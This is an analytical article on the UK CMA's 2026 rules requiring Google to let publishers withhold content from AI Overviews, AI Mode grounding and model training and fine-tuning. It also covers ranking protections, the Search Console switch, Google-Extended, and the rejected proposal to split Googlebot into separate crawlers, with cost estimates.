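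- **Paragraph 2(b), the control itself.** Google would have to give publishers "effective controls" to withhold their Search Content from the grounding of search generative AI features. When someone asks a question, Google would have to skip the withheld pages while gathering material for the AI answer. It would also stop linking to them there, because the CMA treats grounding an answer and displaying its sources as one use.
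- **Paragraph 3(a), new products.** The controls would have to "evolve in an appropriate way" as Google's AI products change. The CMA expected Google to review them actively and extend them to new features on release.
- **Paragraph 3(b)(i), ranking.** Google could not keep or introduce ranking signals "whose purpose is to downrank opted-out Search Content" in the rest of search. A ranking signal is any piece of information that Google's software uses to put results in order.
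- **Paragraph 3(b)(ii), display.** Google could not show content differently in the rest of search depending on whether the publisher had opted out. The CMA read this as covering any change that could reduce the click-through rate, so an opted-out page would keep its snippet.
- **Paragraph 3(c), circumvention.** Google could not try to get round a publisher's choice by acquiring the same content "through other sources". The CMA's example was paying another company to crawl a site that had opted out.

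The ban on circumvention had an exception, because the CMA thought it reasonable for Google to take withheld content from open-source datasets, which anyone can download, as long as those datasets had obtained it legally. Many respondents objected, including the Financial Times, the Guardian's owner and DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail. Several pointed out that the legality of some datasets is contested or unclear. The CMA kept the exception in June, reasoning that its concern was with content Google collects by crawling and that open datasets are available to everyone.

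The exception probably matters little for AI answers in search, because grounding depends on current pages and a downloaded collection starts to go out of date as soon as someone compiles it. Old copies are much more useful for training.

### A definition without product names

Google-Extended, the existing setting for AI products outside search, applies to products that Google names, and this had left publishers unsure what it covered. A new control with the same design might apply to "AI Overviews and AI Mode" but not to products Google launched later.

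The CMA therefore expected Google to define the control by function, so that it would cover any service that produces "a substantial amount of generative output" from publisher content in response to users' queries. The CMA wanted publishers to know in advance which future services would be included, and to avoid the impression that Google could choose among them. Google agreed in its response that the definition should not depend on particular products.

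This definition is better than a list, but it leaves some cases unclear. A three-paragraph AI summary is clearly substantial, but a one-line AI description beneath an ordinary link may not be, even if it satisfies some readers who would otherwise have clicked. It is also unclear how the definition applies to an AI agent that reads several websites and makes a booking, since the user may see very little generated text. The CMA committed to monitoring the agents that Google had announced for Search in May.

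Several respondents wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. DMG Media and the Professional Publishers Association warned that if Google bundled the two, publishers who felt obliged to appear in AI Overviews because these are so prominent on the results page would have to accept AI Mode as well. Google told the CMA that the two increasingly work as a single experience. The CMA accepted that separate switches could also be effective but thought they might make the controls too complicated. That is a weak reason for refusing a second switch to large publishers, who already manage far more complicated settings, but a stronger one for owners of small sites.

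### Whole directories and single pages

The draft notes called for publishers to have control over both directories and individual pages. A directory is a section of a website whose pages share the first part of their address, such as everything under "/sport/". The CMA wanted directory-level control so that publishers could easily withdraw a whole site, a genre or their paywalled articles, and page-level control because the benefits of appearing in AI answers can differ between articles.

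Suppose a regional newspaper keeps its free articles in "/news/" and "/sport/" and its subscriber articles in "/premium/". It lets Google crawl all three so that people can find them. An AI Overview then states that a councillor took a bribe, citing a story in "/news/" that reported an inquiry had cleared her.

The editor uses a single setting to withhold "/premium/", including any articles the paper adds there later. She uses a page-level setting to withhold the story about the councillor and leaves the rest of the site alone. Every page keeps its normal link and preview in the ordinary results. Someone who searches for last night's match may still get an AI answer that draws on the paper's report and links to it. A search for the inquiry may also produce an AI answer, but Google can no longer base it on the paper's story.

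The directory setting works here only because of how the paper organises its site. Elsewhere, many subscriber articles sit beside free ones under the same subject heading, and a paper that mixes them would need to mark each subscriber article separately. Its publishing software could do this automatically if the control were a tag in the page's code, like nosnippet. Few papers would bother if someone had to change each article by hand in a Google dashboard.

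The editor may also have to wait, since Google may not detect a new tag until it next crawls the page. In a footnote to the draft, the CMA suggested that publishers could use Search Console to remove a single page from AI answers more quickly, without removing it from ordinary results. The CMA asked for views on this, but the final rule sets no deadline for a block to take effect.

The false claim may still appear in AI answers after the editor withholds the story. Google argued, reasonably, that page-level opt-outs would not necessarily fix systematic errors. Other sites may have repeated the claim, and the AI answer could become less accurate without the original story. But the editor also wants to stop Google from citing her paper for something it never reported, and a page-level control does that.

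The subscriber articles have a similar weakness. On the help page for the *Search generative AI control* it later launched, Google warns publishers that AI answers may still include similar content from other sites. If a rival rewrites one of the paper's exclusives, Google can ground an answer in the rival's version. The rule against circumvention probably does not prevent this, because Google would have crawled the rival's page in the normal way and the rival would have made its own choice about AI answers. The same seems to apply to an article the paper has licensed to another website, so a publisher with many licensing partners may need to ask each of them to opt out too.

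### Could a site still lose its ranking?

The draft banned only intentional demotion. In the notes, the CMA accepted that opting out might still change a page's ranking indirectly, through "second order effects" that Google could not entirely prevent.

Neither the draft notes nor the final ones give an example of such an effect, but it could happen as follows. Suppose that Google's software treats clicks as evidence that a page is useful, and that the newspaper's match report gets 800 visits a week from its ordinary Google link and 200 from a link in an AI Overview. When the paper opts out, it loses those 200 visits. If the software counts both kinds of click, it now rates the report as less useful than a rival's report that stayed in the AI Overview. The paper's report slips from third place to fourth in the search results, gets fewer clicks on its ordinary link and may then slip again,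 even though nobody at Google intended to punish the paper.

Opting out could also bring a paper more clicks. If the AI answer is worse without the paper's report, more people may scroll down to the ordinary results and click on it. It is hard to know which effect would be larger without Google's internal data.

The CMA had reason not to ban every unintended effect of opting out, because Google would then have had to answer for any fall in an opted-out page's ranking, including falls caused by a better article elsewhere. But a publisher loses the same traffic whether or not Google intended the demotion. As a middle course, the CMA could have required Google to measure how opting out affects ranking and publish the result. Google has the means to do this, since it has already used a randomised experiment to measure how AI Overviews affect clicks, but the text of the rule does not require such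 a test.

Publishers can do some checking themselves in Search Console, which shows how often a site's links appear in search, how often people click on them and their average position. If the newspaper's withheld pages all fell sharply within days of the opt-out while its other pages held steady, the editor would have good grounds for a complaint. A slow decline would be much weaker evidence, because rankings also change with the news, competitors' articles and Google's routine updates.

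Opting out can also change a site's average position in Search Console, even if every ordinary link stays where it was. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), a site's overall totals include its appearances in AI features, which a site loses when it opts out. The separate AI report that Google introduced in June helps publishers account for this by showing how many appearances came from AI features. The report covered only appearances at first, but Dobler (2026), in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, noted that Google would also have to report clicks from 3 December for users in Great Britain.

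Page-level control would allow a fairer test. The newspaper could take 200 similar articles, withhold a random 100 from AI answers and compare how the two groups' ordinary links perform over several months. This would measure the average effect on individual pages but miss any damage to the whole site's standing, because that would affect both groups equally.

Even a clear result would not prove a breach, because the ban depends on Google's purpose. The evidence of that purpose would be in Google's code and internal documents, which the CMA, unlike a publisher, can demand.

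It is easier to check whether Google has removed a site from its AI answers. The site's appearances in the AI report should fall to zero, and staff can run some searches by hand. They cannot check thousands of results automatically, because Google's terms of service forbid scraping. They also might not notice if Google used a page to write an answer without linking to it, unless the answer repeated distinctive wording or a fact that no other site had published.

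### How Google's position changed

Before the consultation opened, Google told the CMA that a control over grounding in search was technically feasible. It was more guarded in public, saying in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, published on the day the consultation opened, that it was "exploring updates" that would let sites opt out. It warned that new controls must not "break" Search by making it fragmented or confusing, and must be simple for website owners to use.

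In February, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, told publishers that letting sites opt out of AI Overviews without affecting search was a "huge engineering project" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*). On 18 March, three weeks after the deadline for written responses, Google announced that it was "developing" controls to let sites opt out of generative AI features in Search. It gave no launch date and did not mention controls for individual directories or pages.

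Google began testing the control on 3 June, less than four months after Connal's remark. She may not have exaggerated, because a company of Google's size can finish a huge project in a few months. The control also did not work for single pages, which was the part Google resisted longest.

In its consultation response, Google argued that page-level control would require constant re-crawling, which would impose costs on both Google and publishers, and would give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling would be necessary. It also pointed out that Google already offered page-by-page settings for other purposes, a point two respondents had made when proposing a similar tag for AI answers. Google later confirmed to the CMA that it could introduce page-level control if given nine months.

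By then the March announcement had also weakened any argument that the basic control would be too burdensome. The CMA cited the announcement to support its estimate of Google's costs.

### What the CMA changed in June

The final rule kept the January design but changed its wording in ways that matter to publishers. The table compares the January draft with the text the CMA imposed on 3 June and the CMA's final notes.

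| Subject | Draft, 28 January | Final version, 3 June |
|---|---|---|
| Directory-level and page-level control | In the notes | In the rule, and publishers must be able to use it "effectively and efficiently" |
| Ranking | No signals whose purpose is to demote opted-out content | No penalties for using the controls, with demotion as an example |
| Display elsewhere in search | No difference between opted-in and opted-out content | In the notes: no adverse change whose purpose is to treat opted-out content differently |
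| Buying content from another crawler | Google should not do this | Google should not do this "knowingly" |
| Agreements with publishers about the controls | No provision | In the notes: Google may negotiate them |
| Start date | Six months after the decision | 3 December 2026, or 3 March 2027 for page-level control |

Several publishers wanted a control that their software could operate automatically, that worked with other companies' systems and that took effect quickly. Google told the CMA that requiring these features would be disproportionate. The CMA left them out of the rule, but it recognised that publishers would gain little from a control that was difficult to use. It chose the broader wording "effectively and efficiently" and said it would discuss the details with Google before the deadline. A newspaper that had to change hundreds of articles by hand could reasonably argue that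 the control was not efficient, but the CMA would have to decide whether it agreed.

The CMA allowed nine months for page-level control as a concession to Google, which said it needed time for extra engineering. Some publishers had thought even six months was too long, since Google could build on its existing systems. The CMA will also consider whether the requirement for directory-level and page-level control is still appropriate if the industry settles on a different standard from Google's. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on a common way for websites to state their preferences about AI.

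The protection against penalties now has its own paragraph, paragraph 9, and is broader than in the draft. Google may not "seek to prevent" publishers from using the controls, and demotion is only one example of a forbidden penalty. The paragraph could therefore arguably stop Google from imposing worse terms in another of its services because a publisher had opted out.

Paragraph 9 also applies outside the UK, because the CMA recognised that publishers might fear demotion in other countries for opting out in the UK. The duties to provide controls apply only to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location that a person's device reports.

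The final version gives publishers weaker protection over how their search results are displayed. If Google added large photographs to ordinary results only for sites that take part in its AI answers, this would have been a breach under the draft whatever Google's reason, because a listing's appearance would have depended on the publisher's choice. Under the final notes, Google could argue that it wanted to make results more attractive, and the CMA would have to consider whether the real purpose was to draw clicks away from sites that had opted out. Snippets are safer, because the CMA kept its statement that publishers should not lose features of that kind by opting out.

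The notes also allow Google to promote the benefits of its AI features and to negotiate with a publisher over whether it will use the controls. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that publishers with new Google deals could not opt out. A publisher may be happy to give up the option for money, and a ban on such agreements would have made it harder to sell content for use in AI answers. But the deals may leave some of the publishers with the most valuable content unable to use the controls until their contracts end.

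### The control in Search Console

Google's control is a setting called "Search generative AI" in Search Console. According to the help page, Google gives the owner of a site three choices:

- Include the site's links and content in AI features, which is the default.
- Exclude them, so that Google neither grounds AI answers in the site's content nor links to it there.
- Inherit the choice made for a larger part of the same site.

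When Google announced the test on 3 June, it said the switch would cover AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover. A site that opts out receives no visits from these features. Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of search. Most content should disappear from AI answers within one or two days, though some can take longer. The switch does not affect AI training or override choices that a business has made in other Google services, such as Google Ads. According to Search Engine Journal, Google said it would start acting on publishers' choices on 17 June.

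Google's help page says a site owner can register part of a site as a separate "property" in Search Console and give it its own setting. The regional newspaper could register the address of "/premium/", exclude it and leave the rest of the site in. This contradicts PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, which describes the control as working for a whole domain and not for subdirectories.

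This arrangement seems to meet the requirement for directory-level control, if a little clumsily. The help page does not describe a setting for individual articles. Until Google introduces one, the editor who wants to keep the story about the councillor out of AI answers must either exclude all of "/news/" or use nosnippet and lose the story's preview.

Google first offered the control to selected site owners in the UK and said it would later extend it worldwide. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) reported that by 9 July some owners in the United States and other countries had it too. In August, Search Engine Journal reported that some accounts still lacked it. A partial rollout was acceptable as a test, but since 3 December the rule has required Google to offer effective controls to publishers generally, including foreign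 publishers whose content appears in AI answers in the UK.

The help page does not distinguish between searches in different countries, which suggests that a site that opts out disappears from Google's AI answers everywhere. This goes further than the UK rule requires. A worldwide opt-out may suit a local newspaper, but a publisher with many foreign readers might prefer to opt out only in the UK and observe the effect. The Guardian, for example, earns 38% of its revenue overseas.

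Other countries may add their own demands. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 8 October Turkey issued an interim order requiring Google to let news publishers opt out of its AI answers while remaining in search. The order also covers non-discrimination and terms based on the value of publishers' content.

Reliable figures on uptake should come from Google's compliance reports, which must include data on how publishers use each control. The CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary of these reports. Low uptake could mean that most publishers value their place in AI answers, or that they do not know about the opt-out, fear losing traffic or have signed contracts that prevent them from using it.

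In August, NewzDash, which tracks news sites' visibility in search, found that Google was showing "Top Stories", its panel of news links, inside some AI Overviews in the United States. Search Engine Journal pointed out that a publisher that opts out of AI answers might also lose its place in those panels. This was an inference from American search results, and Google had not confirmed it.

If Google did the same in the UK, the rule might not help. The final text protects opted-out publishers from worse treatment in general search "outside of search generative AI features". This protection clearly covers a Top Stories panel in the ordinary results, but it may not cover the same panel within an AI Overview. As Google moves more of the results page into its AI features, the protection covers less and publishers give up more by opting out. The CMA could argue that placing a news panel within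 an AI feature does not make the panel itself an AI feature, or it could change the rule.

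## The opt-out from AI training

Google's new switch in Search Console does not affect AI training, so publishers that want to keep pages out of training have to use the older Google-Extended setting in robots.txt. Paragraph 2(a) of the January draft would have required Google to offer this kind of control over both the training and the grounding of its broader generative AI services, such as the Gemini assistant.

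The CMA expected Google to provide the opt-out through its existing Google-Extended setting rather than build a new one. In its draft notes, it called for Google to make any necessary changes to the setting and publish a clear explanation of its purpose, its main exceptions and the content it covers.

### What Google-Extended covers

Google defined the setting by naming Gemini and Vertex AI products. Its guidance for website owners was vaguer, recommending the setting to limit training and grounding in "some of Google's other systems". Google had already rewritten its description of the setting once in response to publishers' feedback, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*. The earlier version referred to whether sites "help improve" the named products.

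Publishers were still unsure what Google-Extended covered and how that would change as Google's products changed. For example, if Google launched a travel planner that wrote itineraries from web pages, a publisher that had opted out through Google-Extended a year earlier would not know whether Google would treat the planner as part of Gemini.

The CMA responded with the same definition by function that it proposed for search, and in June it also widened the wording of the rule itself. The draft had covered services outside search only if they offered "information retrieval capabilities". The final text drops that condition and adds the models that generate the responses. In the final notes, the CMA also calls for Google to extend its controls to new services as it develops them, because the training has already happened by the time a service is released.

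Publishers got less clarity than the draft had promised about which products are covered. Google objected that a list of covered products would contradict a definition based on function, and the CMA dropped the list, partly so that Google wouldn't have to update it constantly for minor product changes. The objection is weak, because Google could have published a general definition with current examples beneath it. Publishers may now have to work out from a general description whether a particular product is covered.

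### One switch for two uses

Google-Extended blocks training and grounding together, so a publisher can't block one and allow the other. A regional newspaper, for example, might want Gemini to cite its match reports, because some readers will follow the link, but not want Google to train models on them.

The CMA asked for evidence on splitting the switch. The BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian's owner were among many respondents who wanted separate controls, either because the uses serve different purposes or because publishers could then bargain over each one. Google replied that a split would not address the CMA's stated concern about confusion over the setting's scope, and would not benefit consumers. It also warned of "free-riding", in which publishers would take the visits that come from grounding while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. But a publisher that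 allows grounding already gives Google current content for its answers in return for those visits.

Google may have commercial reasons to prefer broad switches. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026), a response from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, cites an internal Google presentation from 2024 that emerged in the US search antitrust case. The presentation set out possible publisher controls and recommended one that bundled several uses together. It also advised against offering control over grounding, so that Google could make money from grounding later.

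In June the CMA kept the single switch. It said it had seen no evidence that a split was necessary to address its two concerns outside search, which were Google's advantage over rival AI companies and the confusion about scope. It also did not require page-by-page control over Google-Extended. In January it had reasoned that this would be more burdensome for Google, and that publishers who withhold too much from Gemini lose less than those who withhold too much from search.

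### The dispute over fine-tuning

The draft gave publishers no control over training inside search. This mattered mainly for fine-tuning, because Google-Extended already let publishers keep their content out of the training of the Gemini foundation models from which Google derives its search models. A newspaper could have kept its articles out of the foundation model and, with the draft's new control, out of the grounding of AI Overviews, but Google could still have used those articles to fine-tune the model that writes AI Overviews.

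Google saw no realistic prospect of this harming publishers because, it said, fine-tuning teaches a model a skill rather than current facts. A model might learn from thousands of examples how to condense five search results into one paragraph without retaining the score of any match.

A trade association disputed this at the February roundtable, according to the CMA's *Search SMS* (2026). Cooper and Arnao called Google's claim false on its face, given how many publishers object to the practice and the litigation under way. They added that publishers are harmed if Google benefits from fine-tuning on their content and they get nothing in return. The objections do not prove that anyone loses visits, but the point about uncompensated benefit is a good one. Well-edited articles can be valuable for fine-tuning even if the model retains none of their facts. Fine-tuning could also reduce visits to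 publishers indirectly, by making AI answers good enough that fewer people click through to any source.

Google's other arguments concerned ordinary search results. It said it uses fine-tuned models for several tasks, including interpreting queries and ranking pages. If the newspaper withheld its articles, Google argued, those models might become worse at judging their relevance, and the newspaper could rank lower in the results. Google called the division between "generative" and "ranking" models a false dichotomy, since a model can take on new tasks over time. It said it would probably have to build and run duplicate models to maintain that division.

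DMG Media and the Guardian's owner responded that generative and ranking systems were already separate and could stay separate without a major technical burden. At the roundtable, a trade association said it could not see why separation would require duplicates. Other publishers said they could hardly engage with Google's account because they knew so little about how its systems work.

Publishers also feared that Google would get round the opt-out from grounding by relying more on fine-tuning. The risk is greater for content that changes little from year to year. A model could plausibly learn advice on pruning wisteria in training and repeat it without retrieving the gardener's page, but fine-tuning is a poor way to provide last night's score.

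The draft made this worry harder to dismiss because it defined neither "training" nor "grounding". Cooper and Arnao pointed to techniques that combine the two, such as retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, in which a model learns from documents retrieved by a search. They also asked whether the control would still apply if Google fetched a page for one answer, stored it and reused it for later queries. Since the draft covered only grounding inside search, Google would have had an incentive to classify borderline uses as training.

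At the roundtable, CMA staff said they did not currently think the control had to include fine-tuning to be effective, but invited further submissions.

### How the final rule treats fine-tuning

The CMA changed its mind, and paragraph 3 of the final rule requires effective controls over training and grounding, inside and outside search. The rule does not mention fine-tuning, but the CMA says in its notes that "training" includes it. Under the notes, Google must not train its search generative AI features on content that a publisher has withheld through Google-Extended. The rule now defines those features to include the models that generate their responses.

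| What Google does with a page | January draft | Final rule | Publisher's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains or fine-tunes the models that write AI answers in search | No control required | Control required | Google-Extended |
| Grounds AI answers in search | Control required | Control required | The switch in Search Console |
| Trains models for Gemini and other services outside search | Control required | Control required | Google-Extended |
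| Grounds answers in those services | Control required | Control required | Google-Extended |

The CMA gave three main reasons for letting publishers control the use of their Search Content for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is an important use of that content, so the rule would not achieve its aim without this control. The control would also improve publishers' bargaining position and stop Google from replacing grounding with fine-tuning. In its press release, the CMA said publishers would have control over "the full range of AI use-cases of their content".

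Google's objections about cost had also weakened. Google confirmed to the CMA that it could keep withheld content out of fine-tuning, and later said it did not expect to have to build an additional control. The CMA accepted that the change might affect the quality of Google's models, but not significantly, because Google has a huge existing index and can pay for content it lacks. The CMA concluded that the wider costs would be modest and that the risk to rankings could be mitigated. It withheld part of its reasoning on those costs, so outsiders cannot fully test this conclusion.

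Google's confirmation was narrower than the rule because it applied only to models used "exclusively" to generate AI answers in search, a word the rule's definition does not contain. If a model both generates AI Overviews and helps rank pages, the rule's wording appears to cover it, but Google's confirmation does not. This could matter a good deal, given Google's argument that what a model is used for can change.

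The rule does not cover models that only rank pages or interpret queries. According to Google's help page for the Search Console switch, a site's content may still help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. This exclusion helps publishers because it reduces the risk that opting out of training will damage their ordinary rankings.

The CMA's solution also makes Google-Extended less precise. If the newspaper wants to keep its articles out of fine-tuning for search, it must also give up grounding in Gemini and any visits from Gemini. In January, the single switch covered only uses outside search. The CMA justified it mainly in terms of those uses, although it also thought that more controls inside search would be too complicated.

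A publisher that wants to refuse every AI use has to set both Google-Extended and the Search Console switch. For that publisher, the unclear distinction between training and grounding matters much less than it did under the draft. A publisher that uses only one setting still depends on how Google classifies borderline cases.

### What an opt-out from training cannot undo

Google does not have to remove content that it added to its search AI models before the publisher opted out. It told the CMA that removal would not be feasible, and at the roundtable CMA staff described removing content from trained models as "technically very challenging". Training on an article slightly changes a vast number of parameters that millions of other documents have also changed, so there is no separate copy to delete. The surest way to remove the article would be to retrain the model without it.

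Even publishers that set Google-Extended years ago may be affected, because the setting did not then cover fine-tuning in search. Their position should improve as Google replaces its models, because it is not allowed to train new ones on withheld pages. But companies often build a new model by training an older one further, so some influence of the old content could carry over. The notes do not cover this case.

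The exception for lawfully gathered open datasets matters more for training than for grounding. Suppose an organisation lawfully compiled a public collection of web pages in 2025 that included the newspaper's archive. If the newspaper sets Google-Extended in December 2026, Google stops training on the copies that Googlebot collected, but it may still download the collection and train on the same articles. The CMA defends the exception on the grounds that anyone can use such datasets. That makes sense if the aim is to stop Google from exploiting its position in search, but it does little for a publisher that does not want its work in Gemini.

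As with AI answers in search, opting out does not cover copies of an article on other websites, such as a licensing partner's site or a forum where readers have pasted it. The rule refers to publishers withholding "their" Search Content, so a publisher could argue that its article is still its own wherever Google finds it. But the notes do not describe a way to recognise copies, and Google would normally see only that the other site had allowed training.

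The duty covers only AI output that Google shows to people in the UK, so Google could in theory train a separate model on the withheld pages for use elsewhere. It has little reason to do so, because Google-Extended already works worldwide.

### Where copyright comes in

The CMA's exception covers only datasets that "have obtained content legally". Whether a dataset meets that condition can depend on copyright law, which the rule does not change.

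The UK government has been considering since 2024 whether to change that law for AI. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* lists the four options the government consulted on: leaving the law as it was, strengthening copyright, creating a broad exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), or creating such an exception with a right for owners to opt out. The government originally preferred the last option. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and the preferred option met intense criticism.

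In March 2026 the government abandoned that preference. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, saying the government "no longer has a preferred option". The accompanying report largely deferred decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal on copyright*. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes the new approach as "wait and see", with the government letting the industry develop licensing arrangements and watching other countries before it considers legislation. In June, RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026) summarised the policy as enforcing existing copyright law while working on transparency, technical standards and best practice.

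The CMA imposed an opt-out less than three months after the government stopped favouring one, but the two differ in their effect on publishers' rights. The government's exception would have allowed AI developers to use copyright works unless the owner objected, which would have reduced owners' rights. The CMA's rule adds a restriction on Google and leaves in place whatever rights publishers already have. Even if the newspaper never uses Google-Extended, the rule does not give Google a copyright licence to train on its articles.

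Some respondents wanted the CMA to go further. DMG Media, the Music Publishers Association and others argued that Google should need explicit consent before using content for AI. Corint Media, which manages rights for publishers, and the Movement for an Open Web said publishers had agreed to crawling only so that Google could display and link to their pages. CMA staff told the roundtable that the choice between opt-in and opt-out was for the government to make. In its decision, the CMA kept its rule separate from copyright policy but promised to watch for inconsistent outcomes.

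That separation is legally sound, but it leaves publishers with a default they may not want, since the rule lets Google keep using their content until they opt out. In *The publishers saga continues in the UK with CMA conduct requirements*, Magali Eben, a competition law scholar at the University of Glasgow, places the rule within a wider trend of competition authorities trying to tackle the use of content in AI training, fine-tuning and grounding.

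### A common signal for every crawler

Google-Extended applies only to Google. A publisher that wants to refuse training by other companies has to address their crawlers separately. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is trying to create a common vocabulary so that a site could state its preferences once, in robots.txt or in the headers sent with a page, and any crawler could read them.

The IETF group had the same difficulty as the CMA. Open Future (2026), a think tank, explains that an earlier draft separated AI training, including fine-tuning, from the use of content as input to a trained system. The group then moved towards categories based on what the system produces. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show the group focusing on what content is used for rather than the technical method, though members were still debating the training category.

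Cooper and Arnao urged the CMA to learn from this work and build its controls around results that publishers can see. One draft of the IETF vocabulary, for example, defined "search" as showing a link to the original with only word-for-word excerpts beside it. A publisher can check that on the results page, but it cannot see whether Google has fine-tuned a model on its articles. This is a strong argument for controls over what appears in search, but it helps less with training, which may leave no visible trace. Cooper and Arnao regard it as an open question whether publishers could understand and trust any control over training. The CMA kept its categories of training and grounding and made the rule cover both.

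There is no agreed standard yet. According to IETF meeting notes, the group failed to reach consensus in an earlier attempt to finalise the drafts, and its chairs then proposed cutting the contentious terms and starting with a minimal version. The IETF's entry for a previous draft, Keller and Thomson (2025), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, lists August 2026 as the group's target for submitting a specification for publication. The August version, Keller and Thomson (2026), *AI Preference Vocabulary*, still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus.

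Like robots.txt, a finished standard would let a site express a preference but would not physically stop a crawler, and crawler operators could ignore it unless a law required them to comply. The CMA's rule requires Google to honour the choices publishers make through Google's controls, and Google must report to the CMA on any contribution it makes to industry standards for similar controls. The rule does not require Google to adopt the IETF's signal, and it places no duty on any other AI company.

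## Separate crawlers, the alternative the CMA rejected

Google-Extended and the Search Console switch limit what Google does with pages that Googlebot has already downloaded, so publishers have to trust Google to respect these controls. Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers so they could block the ones they objected to.

The CMA considered a version with separate crawlers for search indexing, for AI training and fine-tuning, and for grounding or summarising. Each of the three would give its own name when it requested a page. The owner of the gardening site could then refuse the training crawler but admit the search crawler, to keep her wisteria page in the ordinary results, and the grounding crawler, if she wanted links from AI answers.

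A publisher could refuse a separate crawler with a line in robots.txt, which the crawler can ignore, or with a firewall, which blocks unwanted requests before they reach the site. Publishers already use both against other AI companies' crawlers, but they cannot use either against Googlebot without leaving Google's search results.

However, Google would still have the search crawler's copy of the wisteria page. AI Overviews take their material from the search index, so blocking the grounding crawler would not by itself stop Google from using that copy in an AI answer. The CMA recognised in January that separation would need further rules to stop Google from recombining data from different crawlers or using it for other purposes.

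### Who wanted separation

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and delivers their pages to visitors, was campaigning for separate crawlers before the CMA published its draft requirements. Digiday's *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince on why Google must ‘play by the same rules’* reports that Prince flew to London soon after Google's designation to make the case to the CMA. Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for blocking crawlers and has proposed a system for charging them.

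Cloudflare also has unusually good data, because so much web traffic passes through its network. In *Google's AI advantage*, a post on the company's blog, Palmieri and Hufnagel compared the crawlers that customers blocked with its tool between July 2025 and January 2026. Nearly seven times as many websites blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. The gap suggests that many of these customers would block a Google crawler used only for AI, though people who use a blocking tool are more inclined than most to block crawlers.

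In its June decision, the CMA cited ten respondents who thought its controls would be less effective than separation, including the BBC, the Guardian's owner and several publishers' associations. Google called separation an extreme structural remedy, and Microsoft and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress considered it disproportionate. Microsoft competes with Google in search, but it may not have wanted a precedent for separation because its own crawler, Bingbot, also combines search and AI crawling, as Palmieri and Hufnagel point out.

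### What it would cost Google

The CMA accepted in January that separation could achieve its aim, but rejected it as more costly than better settings.

Google put its direct costs at over £150 million a year, averaged over five years (the CMA published this range in place of the exact figure). The estimate covers building a second index, the systems to feed it and rules on which products could read it, plus the running costs of crawling, computing and storage. Google also expected to spend heavily on retraining its models with data from the new crawler, and to lose billions of pounds a year because its engineers would have less time to compete with AI assistants. The CMA did not examine these indirect costs in detail because it thought the direct ones were enough to decide the matter.

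Google warned that all its estimates were "directional only". But the CMA's upper estimate for the direct cost of the whole draft publisher rule was £40 million a year, and Google would have to be overstating the direct cost of separation almost fourfold for it to be that low.

Cloudflare (2026), in its response to the consultation, described separation as technically straightforward, saying Google would mainly need to give its crawlers distinct names, such as "Googlebot-search" and "Googlebot-train". DMG Media, in its response, *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*, counted at least 24 crawlers and similar programs that Google already runs, and doubted that adding another would be so expensive.

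The CMA replied that Google's existing specialised crawlers are far smaller than Googlebot. Googlebot made about half of all crawler visits to websites in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and the rest of its crawlers 4.3%. Running a few specialised crawlers is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to crawl the whole web a second time.

The two sides were also estimating the cost of different things. Giving the crawlers new names would cost little if the same systems still stored and processed everything they collected, but it would give publishers little more assurance than a setting does. Google estimated the cost of a separate index with its own access rules, which would give publishers more assurance. The more protection separation offers, the closer its cost is likely to come to Google's figure.

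The CMA made one estimate of its own, that the extra electricity for crawling would cost Google £30 million to £45 million a year. It scaled up the energy use of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, to Google's size, which gave 0.15 terawatt-hours a year. The result implies a price of 20 to 30 pence per kilowatt-hour, based on what UK businesses pay. Google probably pays less, because it buys electricity in bulk and runs most of its data centres outside the UK. The CMA called the method "highly illustrative", and the result supports Google's estimate only loosely.

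### What it would cost websites

Websites pay to send data to every crawler that visits. The CMA estimated that a separate AI crawler would cost them at least £25 million to £50 million a year in data transfer alone. Google estimated that the cost to third parties would be in the hundreds of millions, but its figure included items such as a "chilling effect" on innovation.

The CMA assumed that separation would increase Google's crawling by 30%, because OpenAI's crawlers were operating at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025. It then listed its other inputs in a footnote:

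- Google's index holds 100 million gigabytes.
- Google fetches 30% of it each month.
- Each gigabyte costs $0.12 to send, the price Google's cloud business charges small customers for transfers from Europe to North America.
- The costs arise in years two to five of a five-year period, discounted at 3.5% a year.

The figure of 30% appears twice, as the increase in crawling and as the share of the index fetched each month, and the CMA does not show its intermediate steps. The table, which is not the CMA's own working, reconstructs the calculation both ways and assumes an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

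| Step | 30% applied once | 30% applied twice |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data per month | 30 million GB | 9 million GB |
| Extra data per year | 360 million GB | 108 million GB |
| Cost at $0.12 per GB | $43.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Cost in pounds | £32.5 million | £9.7 million |
| Yearly average over five years, discounted | £24 million | £7 million |

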